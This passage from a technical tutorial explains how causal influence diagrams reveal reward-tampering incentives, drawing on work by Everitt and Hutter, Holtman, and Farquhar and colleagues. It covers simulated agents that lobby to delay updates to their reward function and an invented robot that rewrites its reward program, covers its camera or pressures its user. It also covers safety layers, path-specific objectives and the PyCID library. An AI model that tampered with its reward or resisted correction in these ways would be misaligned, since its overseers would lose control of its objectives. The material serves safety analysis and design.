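A TI-ignoring agent can also make later corrections useless. In an example from Everitt and Hutter, an agent can start a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. Even if the agent predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds, it starts the process because its current reward function rewards every diamond. The user can still change the agent's reward function afterwards, but the process keeps running. In the diagram, this incentive follows the path A_1 → S_2 → S_3 → R_3^1, which remains when the agent plans with its current function.

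### One policy under two assumptions

The 2018 report, which draws the agent's policy as a node π_t at each step, expresses the difference between the two agents in a single symbol. The operator do(…), from the theory of causal graphs, sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. Everitt and Hutter then define two values for a policy π:

- self-corruption aware: E[u | do(π_t = π)]
- self-corruption unaware: E[u | do(π_{t:∞} = π)]

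Here u is the agent's current utility function. The first expression sets the policy to π at step t but allows it to change later. The second keeps the policy at π from step t onwards, whatever happens in the world.

In the example, let π be the policy of taking the short route and delivering rocks. The first expression gives −10, because the user's correction replaces π with another policy before the rocks arrive. The second gives 30, because the agent keeps following π after it meets the user.

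This notation also shows that foreseeing changes to the reward function prevents tampering only if the agent plans with its current reward function. A standard agent's best policy is to maximize the rewards it receives, however the reward function changes. Even if it foresees everything, it therefore has no reason to preserve the reward function, though it does have reason to preserve its disposition to maximize received reward.

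The same reasoning applies to changes in how the agent plans. A self-corruption aware agent resists being turned into an unaware one, because its unaware successor might let somebody change its goals, but an unaware agent doesn't resist becoming aware. A designer who starts with the unaware type can therefore switch later, but may not be able to switch back. Another drawback of the unaware type is that it has no reason to improve its own software or hardware, because it ignores how such improvements would benefit its future policy.

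### Duplicate nodes for what would have happened

Everitt and Hutter's counterfactual design also separates the world the agent acts in from the one that supplies its goal. The designer picks a safe policy, π^safe, and the agent judges the real states by the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed that policy from the start. A diagram of this design, called a twin network, puts a second copy of the affected nodes beside the originals. A tilde marks the copies:

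| Node | Arrows into it | What it stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Ã_1 | S_1 | the action the safe policy would have taken |
| S̃_2 | S_1, Ã_1 | where things would then have been |
| Θ̃^R_2 | Θ^R_1, Θ^R_*, S_1, Ã_1 | the reward function the user would then have left in force |
| R_2 | S_2, Θ̃^R_2 | the reward for the real state under that function |

The two halves share S_1, Θ^R_1 and the user's intentions, Θ^R_*, because the agent's first action comes too late to affect them. Ã_1 is a chance node, since the designer has already fixed the policy. No arrow runs from the real A_1 into the hypothetical half, so the agent can't change the reward function used to evaluate it.

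In the expert-and-fool example, if the safe policy is to stay with the expert and the user wants diamonds, the hypothetical feedback is "diamond" at every step. Asking the fool and taking a rock is then worth 0 instead of 1, while two attempts at a diamond are still worth 0.5, so the agent tries for diamonds.

The agent never observes the hypothetical half, so it has to estimate it. In the 2021 version's pseudo-code, the agent first predicts what would really happen under a candidate plan, including any changes to the reward function. It uses these changes only as evidence of what the user wants, not to judge the plan. Once it has inferred what the user wants from the whole prediction, it works out which reward functions would have resulted under the safe policy. For this step, the code keeps only the first state and the inferred intention from the real half, and samples every other chance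 event again.

The agent may therefore ignore a good correction. Suppose the safe policy is to stand still. When the real robot delivers glass, the user notices that the program mistakes glass for diamond and corrects the program. If the robot had stood still, the user would never have noticed the mistake, so the hypothetical function still contains it.

Everitt and Hutter suggest combining this design, or direct learning, with the TI-ignoring approach. The agent would estimate its reward function by either method but ignore possible changes to the estimation procedure when planning. If the procedure caused trouble, the user could replace it with one that always returns the current reward function, and the agent would have no reason to resist.

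### Two agents that share a diagram

A designer can also produce TI-ignoring behavior by changing the reward formula, and an ordinary influence diagram may then fail to show it. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, gives an agent an input terminal through which authorised people can upload a new reward function. A baseline agent maximizes the reward from whichever function is loaded at each step. A second agent has a "safety layer", which adds a balancing payment whenever the function changes:

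reward = (reward from the new function) + V_old − V_new.

V_old is the total the agent could expect from then on if the old function stayed in force forever, and V_new is the corresponding total for the new function. After an update the agent can expect V_new, and the payment brings this back to V_old, so the update leaves the agent no better or worse off.

Holtman compares the two agents in a simulated car factory. At first a petrol car earns 2 and an electric car 1. After the agent's sixth action, the people upload a function under which a petrol car earns −2. At each step the agent can build ten cars of one kind, or build nine petrol cars and use the remaining resources to lobby against the update. Each act of lobbying delays the update by L steps.

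The baseline agent lobbied at every value of L above zero that Holtman tested, while the agent with the safety layer never lobbied. At L = 2, the baseline agent lobbied at every second step from the sixth onwards, and the update never came.

The influence diagram for these agents has four nodes per step: the signal from the terminal, the rest of the world, the action and the reward. Holtman found that the diagram fits both agents perfectly, so it can't show what is special about the safety layer. The payment changes the formula for the reward but not the list of things the reward depends on. The diagram has a path from the action through the terminal to the reward for both agents, but the payment cancels the incentive in only one of them.

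Holtman also proves that the agent with the safety layer is TI-ignoring, meaning that it always chooses the action it would choose if its current reward function could never change. The proof makes the agent's behavior easier to predict, including its less sensible choices. In another simulation, the agent could give up one step of production to build machinery that raised its output of petrol cars from 10 to 16. Given the chance at the sixth step, it built the machinery but never used it, because the people switched to electric cars immediately afterwards. The baseline agent invested only if it could make up the lost production before the switch.

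Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness and compares it to a government agency that grants subsidies under the old rules until the rules change. The staff may know that the subsidies don't work. The simulated agent likewise has a fully accurate model of the world, including the coming update.

### A learning diagram and a planning diagram

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) solves the drawing problem by using two diagrams from the start. The learning-world diagram shows the agent acting in its environment and adding to its record of observations, and needs no utility nodes. The planning-world diagram contains the decision and utility nodes. It shows a projection that the agent computes from the current state and what it has learned about how the world changes. At each step in the real environment, the agent builds a new planning world, finds the best policy there,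 and takes the action that policy specifies.

Suppose an agent has an input terminal and a reward function that rewards making paperclips. The agent can make ten paperclips or use the terminal to upload a function that gives a reward of 10^10000 per step. Holtman describes two designs with the same learning-world diagram. In the first, the planning world copies the learning world's arrangement, so the terminal's signal at each step determines the reward at that step. In the second, the planning world's arrows are rerouted so that the current signal determines every future reward.

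| Action | Reward in the first step | Next reward if the new signal counts | Next reward if today's signal counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
| upload the huge function | 0 | 10^10000 | at most 10 |

The first agent uploads the huge function. It would fight people for control of the terminal even with a 1 percent chance of winning, since that chance is worth 10^9998. The second agent makes paperclips because its planning diagram has no path from the later signals to a reward.

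The second agent behaves exactly like the 2020 agent with the safety layer. A rerouted arrow now shows what a single diagram had hidden in a formula, but only in the planning diagram. Holtman notes that missing paths in the learning-world diagram generally don't show whether an agent is indifferent to a node.

Holtman also uses the separation to answer a common argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent will remove its safety devices because they interfere with its goals. Holtman objects that the argument treats two agents as one. The agent in the planning world has the goals, but the safety device has no effect in that world, and the agent in the real world only carries out the chosen action.

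The answer deals with direct incentives but leaves indirect ones in place. The terminal's signal has its own node, but its metal parts belong to the rest of the world, and the agent might want them as scrap for paperclips. People are also part of the rest of the world, in the plan as well as in reality. In a second version of the car factory, people attack the agent's petrol machinery if they see the agent still building petrol cars after an update. The real agent obeys updates, so this attack would never happen. But the agent with the safety layer plans as if updates have no effect, so it expects to ignore the update and suffer the attack. For values of L from 0.4 to 0.8, it lobbied to postpone the update and so delay the attack. It did not lobby at the other values tested, including 1, 2 and 5.

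### When the decision-makers disagree about the world

All the decision-makers in an influence diagram plan with the same conditional distributions. Agents 1 and 2 can have different goals, and their information links can give them different knowledge, but they can't start with different opinions about how likely the user is to make a correction.

In the route example, let p be the probability that the user corrects the weights when the agent passes. By the starting weights, a TI-considering agent values the short route at

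−10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 40p,

which is better than the detour's 24 if p is below 0.15. Now suppose the user always makes the correction, but the agent thinks the probability is only 0.1. It values the short route at 26 and takes it. If the analyst puts p = 1 in the diagram, the diagram predicts the wrong route. If the analyst puts p = 0.1, it predicts the right route but makes the correction that follows look unlikely.

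Holtman's method relaxes this assumption by using the agent's learned estimate in the planning diagram and the true distribution in the learning diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues developed labelled sets of diagrams for beliefs about beliefs, and these relax the assumption more generally, since one diagram can have p = 0.1 and another p = 1.

The mistaken agent and the TI-ignoring agent both walk past the user. After a few corrections, the mistaken agent will raise its estimate above 0.15 and start taking the detour, but the TI-ignoring agent will keep to the short route as long as its planning method stays the same.

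Everitt and Hutter warn that an agent may learn the TI-considering view by accident, because that view matches reality. The training algorithm could matter. SARSA, a standard algorithm, updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next, which reflects any change in the agent's behavior, so it may produce TI-considering agents. Q-learning, also standard, assumes that the agent will take the best known action next, so it may produce TI-ignoring ones. The 2018 report says only that methods like SARSA appear to be self-corruption aware in some settings. An analyst who wants to use the TI-ignoring diagram for a trained agent therefore needs evidence about how that agent learned to plan.

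## Checking a finished diagram

A reward diagram can look complete and still lack the path an agent will use. To find such gaps, the analyst can work through the reward process in this order:

1. List the parts of the reward process. Start from the number the agent receives and work backwards, through the program that computes it, the data the program reads, the sensors that supply the data, and the people who can correct any of these.
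2. Decide which parts can change during an episode, whether because of the agent, the user, further training or an accident.
3. Give each part that can change its own node at every time step.
4. Justify every omitted arrow.
5. List every directed path from an action to a reward.
6. Mark the paths the designer wants, using the written conditions on who may influence the reward process and how.
7. Put numbers on the remaining paths.

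Step 4 takes the most work because a readable diagram omits most of the arrows it could have. An acyclic graph of n nodes can have up to n(n − 1)/2 arrows, which is 21 for seven nodes. Some omissions follow from the design. As *Agent Incentives* points out, designers often know the causal relationships because they chose the agent and its objective. For example, someone who wrote a reward program knows what inputs it reads. Other omissions are claims about the world, such as that a robot can't reach the computer room, and these need evidence.

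It also helps to write out the distribution of every node, as Everitt and Hutter do for their combined model, and to compare each node's listed parents with the arrows. The formulas also need checking against the real situation, since Everitt and Hutter's leave out the agent's influence on the reward function. Two nodes may be dependent even if no arrow connects them. If the diagram includes the unknown workings of the world, Θ^T, Everitt and Hutter require that Θ^T and the reward parameters have no common ancestor, because a common cause would make one informative about the other.

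It is easy to overlook a path in step 5. For example, the three-step diagram with only a state and a reward parameter at each step, where the agent observes both, has nine paths from A_1 to the later rewards. Three pass only through states and the agent's action, and the other six pass through a reward parameter.

### A sorting robot

The following example and its numbers are invented. A robot has to put ten parcels into the right bins. Two fall into the right bins without any help, and if the robot works, seven end up there. The reward program gives a reward equal to the share of parcels that look correctly sorted in a camera image, unless the user has entered a higher score. The user enters a score only if asked.

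The robot makes a single choice among four actions. It can work, rewrite the program so that it always outputs a reward of 1, tape a picture of nine sorted parcels over the lens, or pressure the user until they enter a score of 0.8.

| Action | Parcels really sorted | Program | Lens | User's score | Observed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 0.7 | original | clear | none | 0.7 |
| rewrite the program | 0.2 | rewritten | clear | none | 1.0 |
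| cover the camera | 0.2 | original | covered | none | 0.9 |
| press the user | 0.2 | original | clear | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Only working does the task, but rewriting the program earns the most.

In the simplest drawing, one node S̄ contains the parcels, the program, the lens and the user. The only path is A → S̄ → R, and all four actions affect the reward through it. The analyst can predict that the robot will choose the second action but can't say what is wrong with it.

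The analyst can then take the parts out of S̄ one at a time:

| Drawing | Path added | Tampering the analyst can now name |
|---|---|---|
| one state node | A → S̄ → R | none |
| with a reward parameter | A → Θ^R → R | rewriting |
| with an observation and its parameter | A → Θ^O → O → R | rewriting, covering |
| with a human node | A → H → R | rewriting, covering, pressing |

In the third drawing, the state still needs a direct arrow to the reward because it contains the user, whose score does not pass through the camera. Once the user has a separate node, H, the state contains only the parcels and no longer needs that arrow. The robot's work then affects the reward through its own path, A → S → O → R.

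Rewriting is the best action in all four drawings. Splitting a node changes how the analyst describes the causes of the reward, but it doesn't change the reward for any action.

The last drawing has seven nodes and nine arrows, so the analyst has twelve missing arrows to justify. For example, the diagram has no arrow from the image to the user because the analyst assumes that the user doesn't watch the camera.

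### Measuring a path

The analyst can measure how much an action a gains through a node X by comparing two expected rewards:

E[R | a] − E[R | a, do(X = x_0)].

Here x_0 is the value X would have without tampering. The second term keeps the action and all its other effects but resets X to x_0. For the robot, the reset values are the original program, a clear lens and a user who has entered nothing.

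| Action | Observed reward | With the program reset | With the lens reset | With the user reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| work | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| rewrite the program | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| cover the camera | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| press the user | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Rewriting gains 0.8 through the program, covering gains 0.7 through the lens, and pressing gains 0.6 through the user. Working gains nothing through any of them. These figures are the gains under an optimal policy and don't predict the result of a particular training run.

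The gain through a path differs from the advantage over honest work. Rewriting gains 0.8 through the program but earns only 0.3 more than working. This matters when the designer considers a safeguard. Suppose an attempt to rewrite the program succeeds with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. Its expected reward is then

0.2 + 0.8p.

Rewriting beats working if p is above 0.625, but it beats covering the camera only if p is above 0.875. A lock that stops one attempt in five reduces the reward for rewriting to 0.84, so the robot covers the camera instead. It also covers the camera if the lock on the program is perfect. The designer has to deal with all three kinds of tampering to make working the best action.

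The analyst should measure every action, not only the best one. The formal test for an instrumental control incentive starts from an optimal policy, which here rewrites the program to give a reward of 1 whatever the camera shows or the user enters. With these numbers, the test finds an incentive to control the program but none to control the lens, the user or the parcels. If the robot could not change the program, its best policy would be to cover the camera. The test would then find an incentive to control the lens. It would still find none to control the user, because a score of 0.8 is lower than the image's 0.9, and none to control the parcels, because the picture hides the bins.

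The separate gains don't always add up to the total gain. Suppose a fifth action both covers the camera and presses the user. It earns 0.9, the higher of the two scores. Resetting only the lens lowers the reward to the user's score of 0.8, so the gain through the lens appears to be 0.1. Resetting only the user leaves the reward at the image's score of 0.9, so the gain through the user appears to be zero. Resetting both lowers the reward to 0.2, so the combined gain is 0.7. When an action affects several parts of the reward process, the analyst has to reset them together as well as one by one.

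The choice of which node to reset also matters. The image O lies on the paths for both lens tampering and honest work, so resetting it to show two sorted parcels would take 0.5 reward away from a robot that had really sorted seven. Resetting the observation parameter Θ^O removes the picture from the lens and leaves the work visible.

Sometimes x_0 is not a single value. Suppose fog fills the hall on half of all days. On clear days four parcels fall into the right bins unaided and on foggy days none do, so the average is still 0.2. Fog also halves the share of sorted parcels that the camera shows. If the robot covers the lens, the proper reset is a clear lens on clear days and a fogged one on foggy days, which gives an average reward of 0.2. An analyst who draws the lens's condition at random, regardless of the weather, gets 0.15 and overstates the gain from tampering. The formal test in *Agent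 Incentives* avoids this mistake because it changes only the action and keeps the weather the same. Such a comparison is a natural indirect effect in Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

### Changing what the reward depends on

The measurements leave the robot's objective alone. After the analyst has reset the program on paper, the real robot still earns 1.0 for rewriting it. A designer could instead train the robot on the reset rewards, which changes the objective and can change the best action:

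| Parts the objective holds at their untampered values | Work | Rewrite | Cover | Press | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | rewrite |
| program | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | cover |
| program and lens | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | press |
| program, lens and user | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | work |

The second row corresponds to current-RF optimization, in which the robot judges outcomes by the reward function it had before it acted. Everitt and Hutter describe this as a change to the utility function. The change removes the robot's incentive to rewrite the program, but not its incentive to deceive the program.

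Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give the general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state into an ordinary part S and a "delicate" part Z, for which it is hard to specify a reward and which an agent could easily harm by deliberately influencing it. The reward program can be delicate, since a modified program may no longer penalize the agent for modifying it.

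As in the recommender example, the objective scores each action as if Z had developed under a baseline. Here, the baseline is a default action that the designer chooses.

The default has to be an action that leaves the delicate parts alone. If the designer of the sorting robot chose "press the user" as the default, the objective would use a user's score of 0.8 whatever the robot did. All four actions would then earn 0.8, and the robot would have no reason to work.

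The robot can still affect Z by accident. Suppose it can also work faster, which sorts 7.5 parcels on average but knocks the camera round to face the wall. The camera then shows no sorted parcels, so the ordinary reward is 0 and the robot avoids working fast. The path-specific objective is calculated as if the camera had a clear view, so fast work scores 0.75 and becomes the best action, even though the user can no longer see the parcels through the camera.

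Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which means that actions not aimed at Z are unlikely to damage it. They compare a part that is stable but easy to manipulate to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They know of no general way to prove that a system is stable, but one ordinary behavior with a bad outcome would show that it isn't.

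The designer must also be able to calculate the new objective. With a single action, an experimenter could let the robot act, remove the picture from the lens, and compute the reward. According to Farquhar and colleagues, experiments generally can't identify such effects over more than one time step. An early state may affect a later reward both directly and through the delicate part. The objective needs the state's real value on one route and its default value on the other. A single run of the real system can't provide both, so the designer needs a causal model to simulate them.

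### Common errors and their signs

**Tampering hidden in a coarse state.** Resetting a node that mixes the task with the reward process takes reward away from both honest work and tampering. For example, resetting S̄ in the robot's first drawing to what it would be if the robot had done nothing lowers the reward for working from 0.7 to 0.2 and the reward for rewriting from 1.0 to 0.2. After S̄ is split, resetting the parcels affects only the reward for working, and resetting the program affects only the reward for rewriting. If resetting a node lowers both rewards, the analyst has to split it or reset something further upstream, as with the camera image.

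**An analyst may mistake a path for proof of an incentive.** A better robot might sort all ten parcels and earn 1.0 by working. The graph would be the same, and rewriting would still gain 0.8 through the program, but the robot would no longer earn more by tampering than by working. In the expert-and-fool example, whether the agent tampers depends on a probability that the graph doesn't show. The analyst can check for this error by comparing the rewards for tampering with the reward for the best honest action. If no tampering action earns more, the agent has no present incentive to tamper, though the path is still a possible danger.

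**An arrow omitted for tidiness.** If changing one part affects another and the diagram has no path between them, an arrow is missing. Suppose the designer reacts to the covered camera by taking the score from the user alone, who will now score every batch. The user watches the camera's picture on a monitor in the office, so the diagram needs an arrow from O to H, and covering the camera still earns 0.9. The designer assumes that the user will walk over and look at the bins, in which case covering the camera would earn only 0.2. The designer could have discovered the mistake by covering the camera in a test and checking whether the user's score changed.

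Everitt and Hutter say that their three assumptions about the reward function, each shown by a missing arrow, "would be easy to miss without careful causal modeling".

**One diagram represents both reality and the plan.** A robot that plans with its current reward function covers the camera, as in the second row of the table of objectives. A diagram of the rewards it would actually receive still has the path A → Θ^R → R, and the best action in that diagram is to rewrite the program. An analyst who reads the robot's incentives from this diagram will protect the computer and leave the camera exposed. A mismatch between the best action in the diagram and the action the robot's planning method would select indicates this error. Farquhar and colleagues read incentives from the modified graph that the agent optimizes, not from the graph of its environment.

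The analyst can avoid the error by labeling each diagram as a picture of either what happens or what the agent optimizes. The diagram also needs to be checked again if the algorithm changes, since Everitt and colleagues note that different algorithms and training methods can lead to different diagrams.

### Software

*PyCID* (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) introduced a Python library for drawing and analyzing causal influence diagrams. The user lists the arrows and says which nodes are decisions and which are utilities, and the library treats the rest as chance nodes. This is enough for many graphical checks. To calculate rewards, the user also lists the possible actions for each decision and gives every other node a distribution or a function of its parents.

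For the sorting robot, the analyst would enter the nine arrows, the four actions and the rule for the reward into PyCID, which can then find the best policy. PyCID can also calculate the expected utility of a given action while an intervention fixes another node, and this expected utility is the second term in the path measure. Fox and colleagues left a numerical measure of instrumental control incentives for later because it requires full structural causal models. An analyst can often work around this. In the fog example, they could calculate the effect separately for clear and foggy days and then average the two.

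The library also checks four graphical properties of diagrams with one decision:

| Property | What it means for a node |
|---|---|
| value of information | the agent could benefit from observing it before acting |
| response incentive | the agent could benefit from letting it influence the decision |
| value of control | the agent could benefit from setting it, whether or not it has any way to do so |
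| instrumental control incentive | the agent could benefit from influencing it through the decision |

These checks only show which incentives are possible for some choice of numbers. In the last drawing of the robot, every node lies on a path from the action to the reward, so the check for instrumental control incentives would list them all, including the parcels. The analyst has to use the designer's conditions and the calculated rewards to identify which incentives are dangerous. A response incentive can be desirable. For example, a designer may want an agent's best decision to depend on whether somebody has pressed its shutdown button.

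For diagrams with several decisions, PyCID can find paths and optimal policies, but it doesn't check incentives. It can also give each decision to a different agent. Analysts use this to draw a robot that foresees changes to its own reward function, and they then need to choose the right kind of solution. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A subgame perfect equilibrium also requires each later choice to be the best available if that point is ever reached.

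Fox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two taxis that choose in turn between an expensive hotel and a cheap one:

| First taxi | Second taxi | Payoff to the first | Payoff to the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| expensive | expensive | 2 | 2 |
| expensive | cheap | 5 | 3 |
| cheap | expensive | 3 | 5 |
| cheap | cheap | 1 | 1 |

In one Nash equilibrium, the second taxi goes to the expensive hotel whatever the first does, so the first goes to the cheap one. But if the first taxi took the expensive hotel, the second would do better at the cheap one, with a payoff of 3 instead of 2. So in the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the first taxi takes the expensive hotel and the second takes the cheap one. A robot that plans by backwards induction reasons about its later self in this way, so the analyst should use PyCID to find subgame perfect equilibria.

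The library can also generate random diagrams, which helps when an analyst suspects that a general rule about paths is false and wants a counterexample.

The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page lists version 0.8.2, which needs Python 3.8 or later. Some code from the 2021 paper no longer runs as printed. Since version 0.7, a function's argument names must match the capitalization of the node names, and version 0.8 replaced several commands for finding equilibria. Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source software, dates version 0.8.2 to September 2023 and lists the library as alpha, an early stage of development. In August 2025, it recorded no code changes or issue activity in the previous 90 days. The library is still usable for small examples, but an analyst who depends on it should keep to one version and check a few results by hand.

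An alternative is pyAgrum, a C++ and Python library that supports ordinary influence diagrams and limited-memory ones, in which a decision-maker can forget earlier observations. In 2021, Fox and colleagues found it hard to install and noted that it didn't cover causal or multi-agent influence diagrams.

### Building a diagram from parts

Many reward processes contain similar parts, such as a camera or a procedure for user corrections. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines a kind of model that analysts can assemble from such parts. Its examples come from economics, but this kind of model also suits reward diagrams.

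Benthall and Lujan call each part a structural causal decision model. It resembles an influence diagram with its equations filled in, except that some nodes may be open inputs with no parents and no distribution. Two parts fit together if every variable they share, which together form the "bridge", is an open input of one of them. For the sorting robot, the bridge could be the camera's image. One part could produce the image from the parcels and the condition of the lens, and the other could compute a reward from the image, the program and the user's score. An analyst can test the camera part separately and reuse it in another diagram.

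The combined diagram can lack an arrow even if each part is correct by itself, because it contains only the arrows its parts already had. For example, if the part for the user has no input for the image, the combined diagram won't show that the user watches the camera's image on a monitor.

One of the paper's examples shows how a diagram can omit a variable needed to connect one time step to the next. A consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods. In the basic version, the first period affects the second only through savings, so savings are the only connecting variable needed. In the other version, high spending in the first period makes the same spending less satisfying in the second, so the connecting variables must also include past spending. Similarly, for a robot that can change its reward function, the connecting variables must include the reward parameter as well as the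 positions of the objects.

A good division also saves computation. Suppose each of two parts allows 1,000 policies and the bridge has ten possible values. Searching every combination of policies takes 1,000 × 1,000 = 1,000,000 trials. Solving the later part for each value of the bridge and then solving the earlier part takes 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 trials.

Benthall and Lujan prove that the later part can be solved first if the bridge has no further connection to the later rewards once the later decisions and everything observed for them are known. In a diagram without user corrections, a robot that observes both the state and its current reward function meets this condition. The condition fails if the robot can't tell whether its program has changed, because the hidden program still affects its reward. It can fail in the same way if the user's hidden wishes influence later corrections.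 The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a diagram that fails it may still be solvable in stages.

To model a longer episode, the analyst draws one period and specifies which variable at its end supplies each open input of the next. Adding a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, makes this a structural causal decision process. In a reward diagram, the state and reward parameter at the end of one period would become those at the start of the next. To draw the plan of an agent that ignores changes to its reward function, the analyst could instead carry forward the parameter from the start of the period. The models of the real process and the agent's plan would then use the same drawing and differ only in that connection.

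The framework can also represent what an agent remembers. In one example, the agent decides how accurately to store information from one period to the next, with a larger penalty for greater accuracy. A similar model could describe a robot that chooses which logs to keep. The paper considers only a single agent, so it doesn't yet cover a robot whose later self has different goals. Benthall and Lujan plan to extend the framework to several agents, and they are still developing the accompanying software, scikit-agent.
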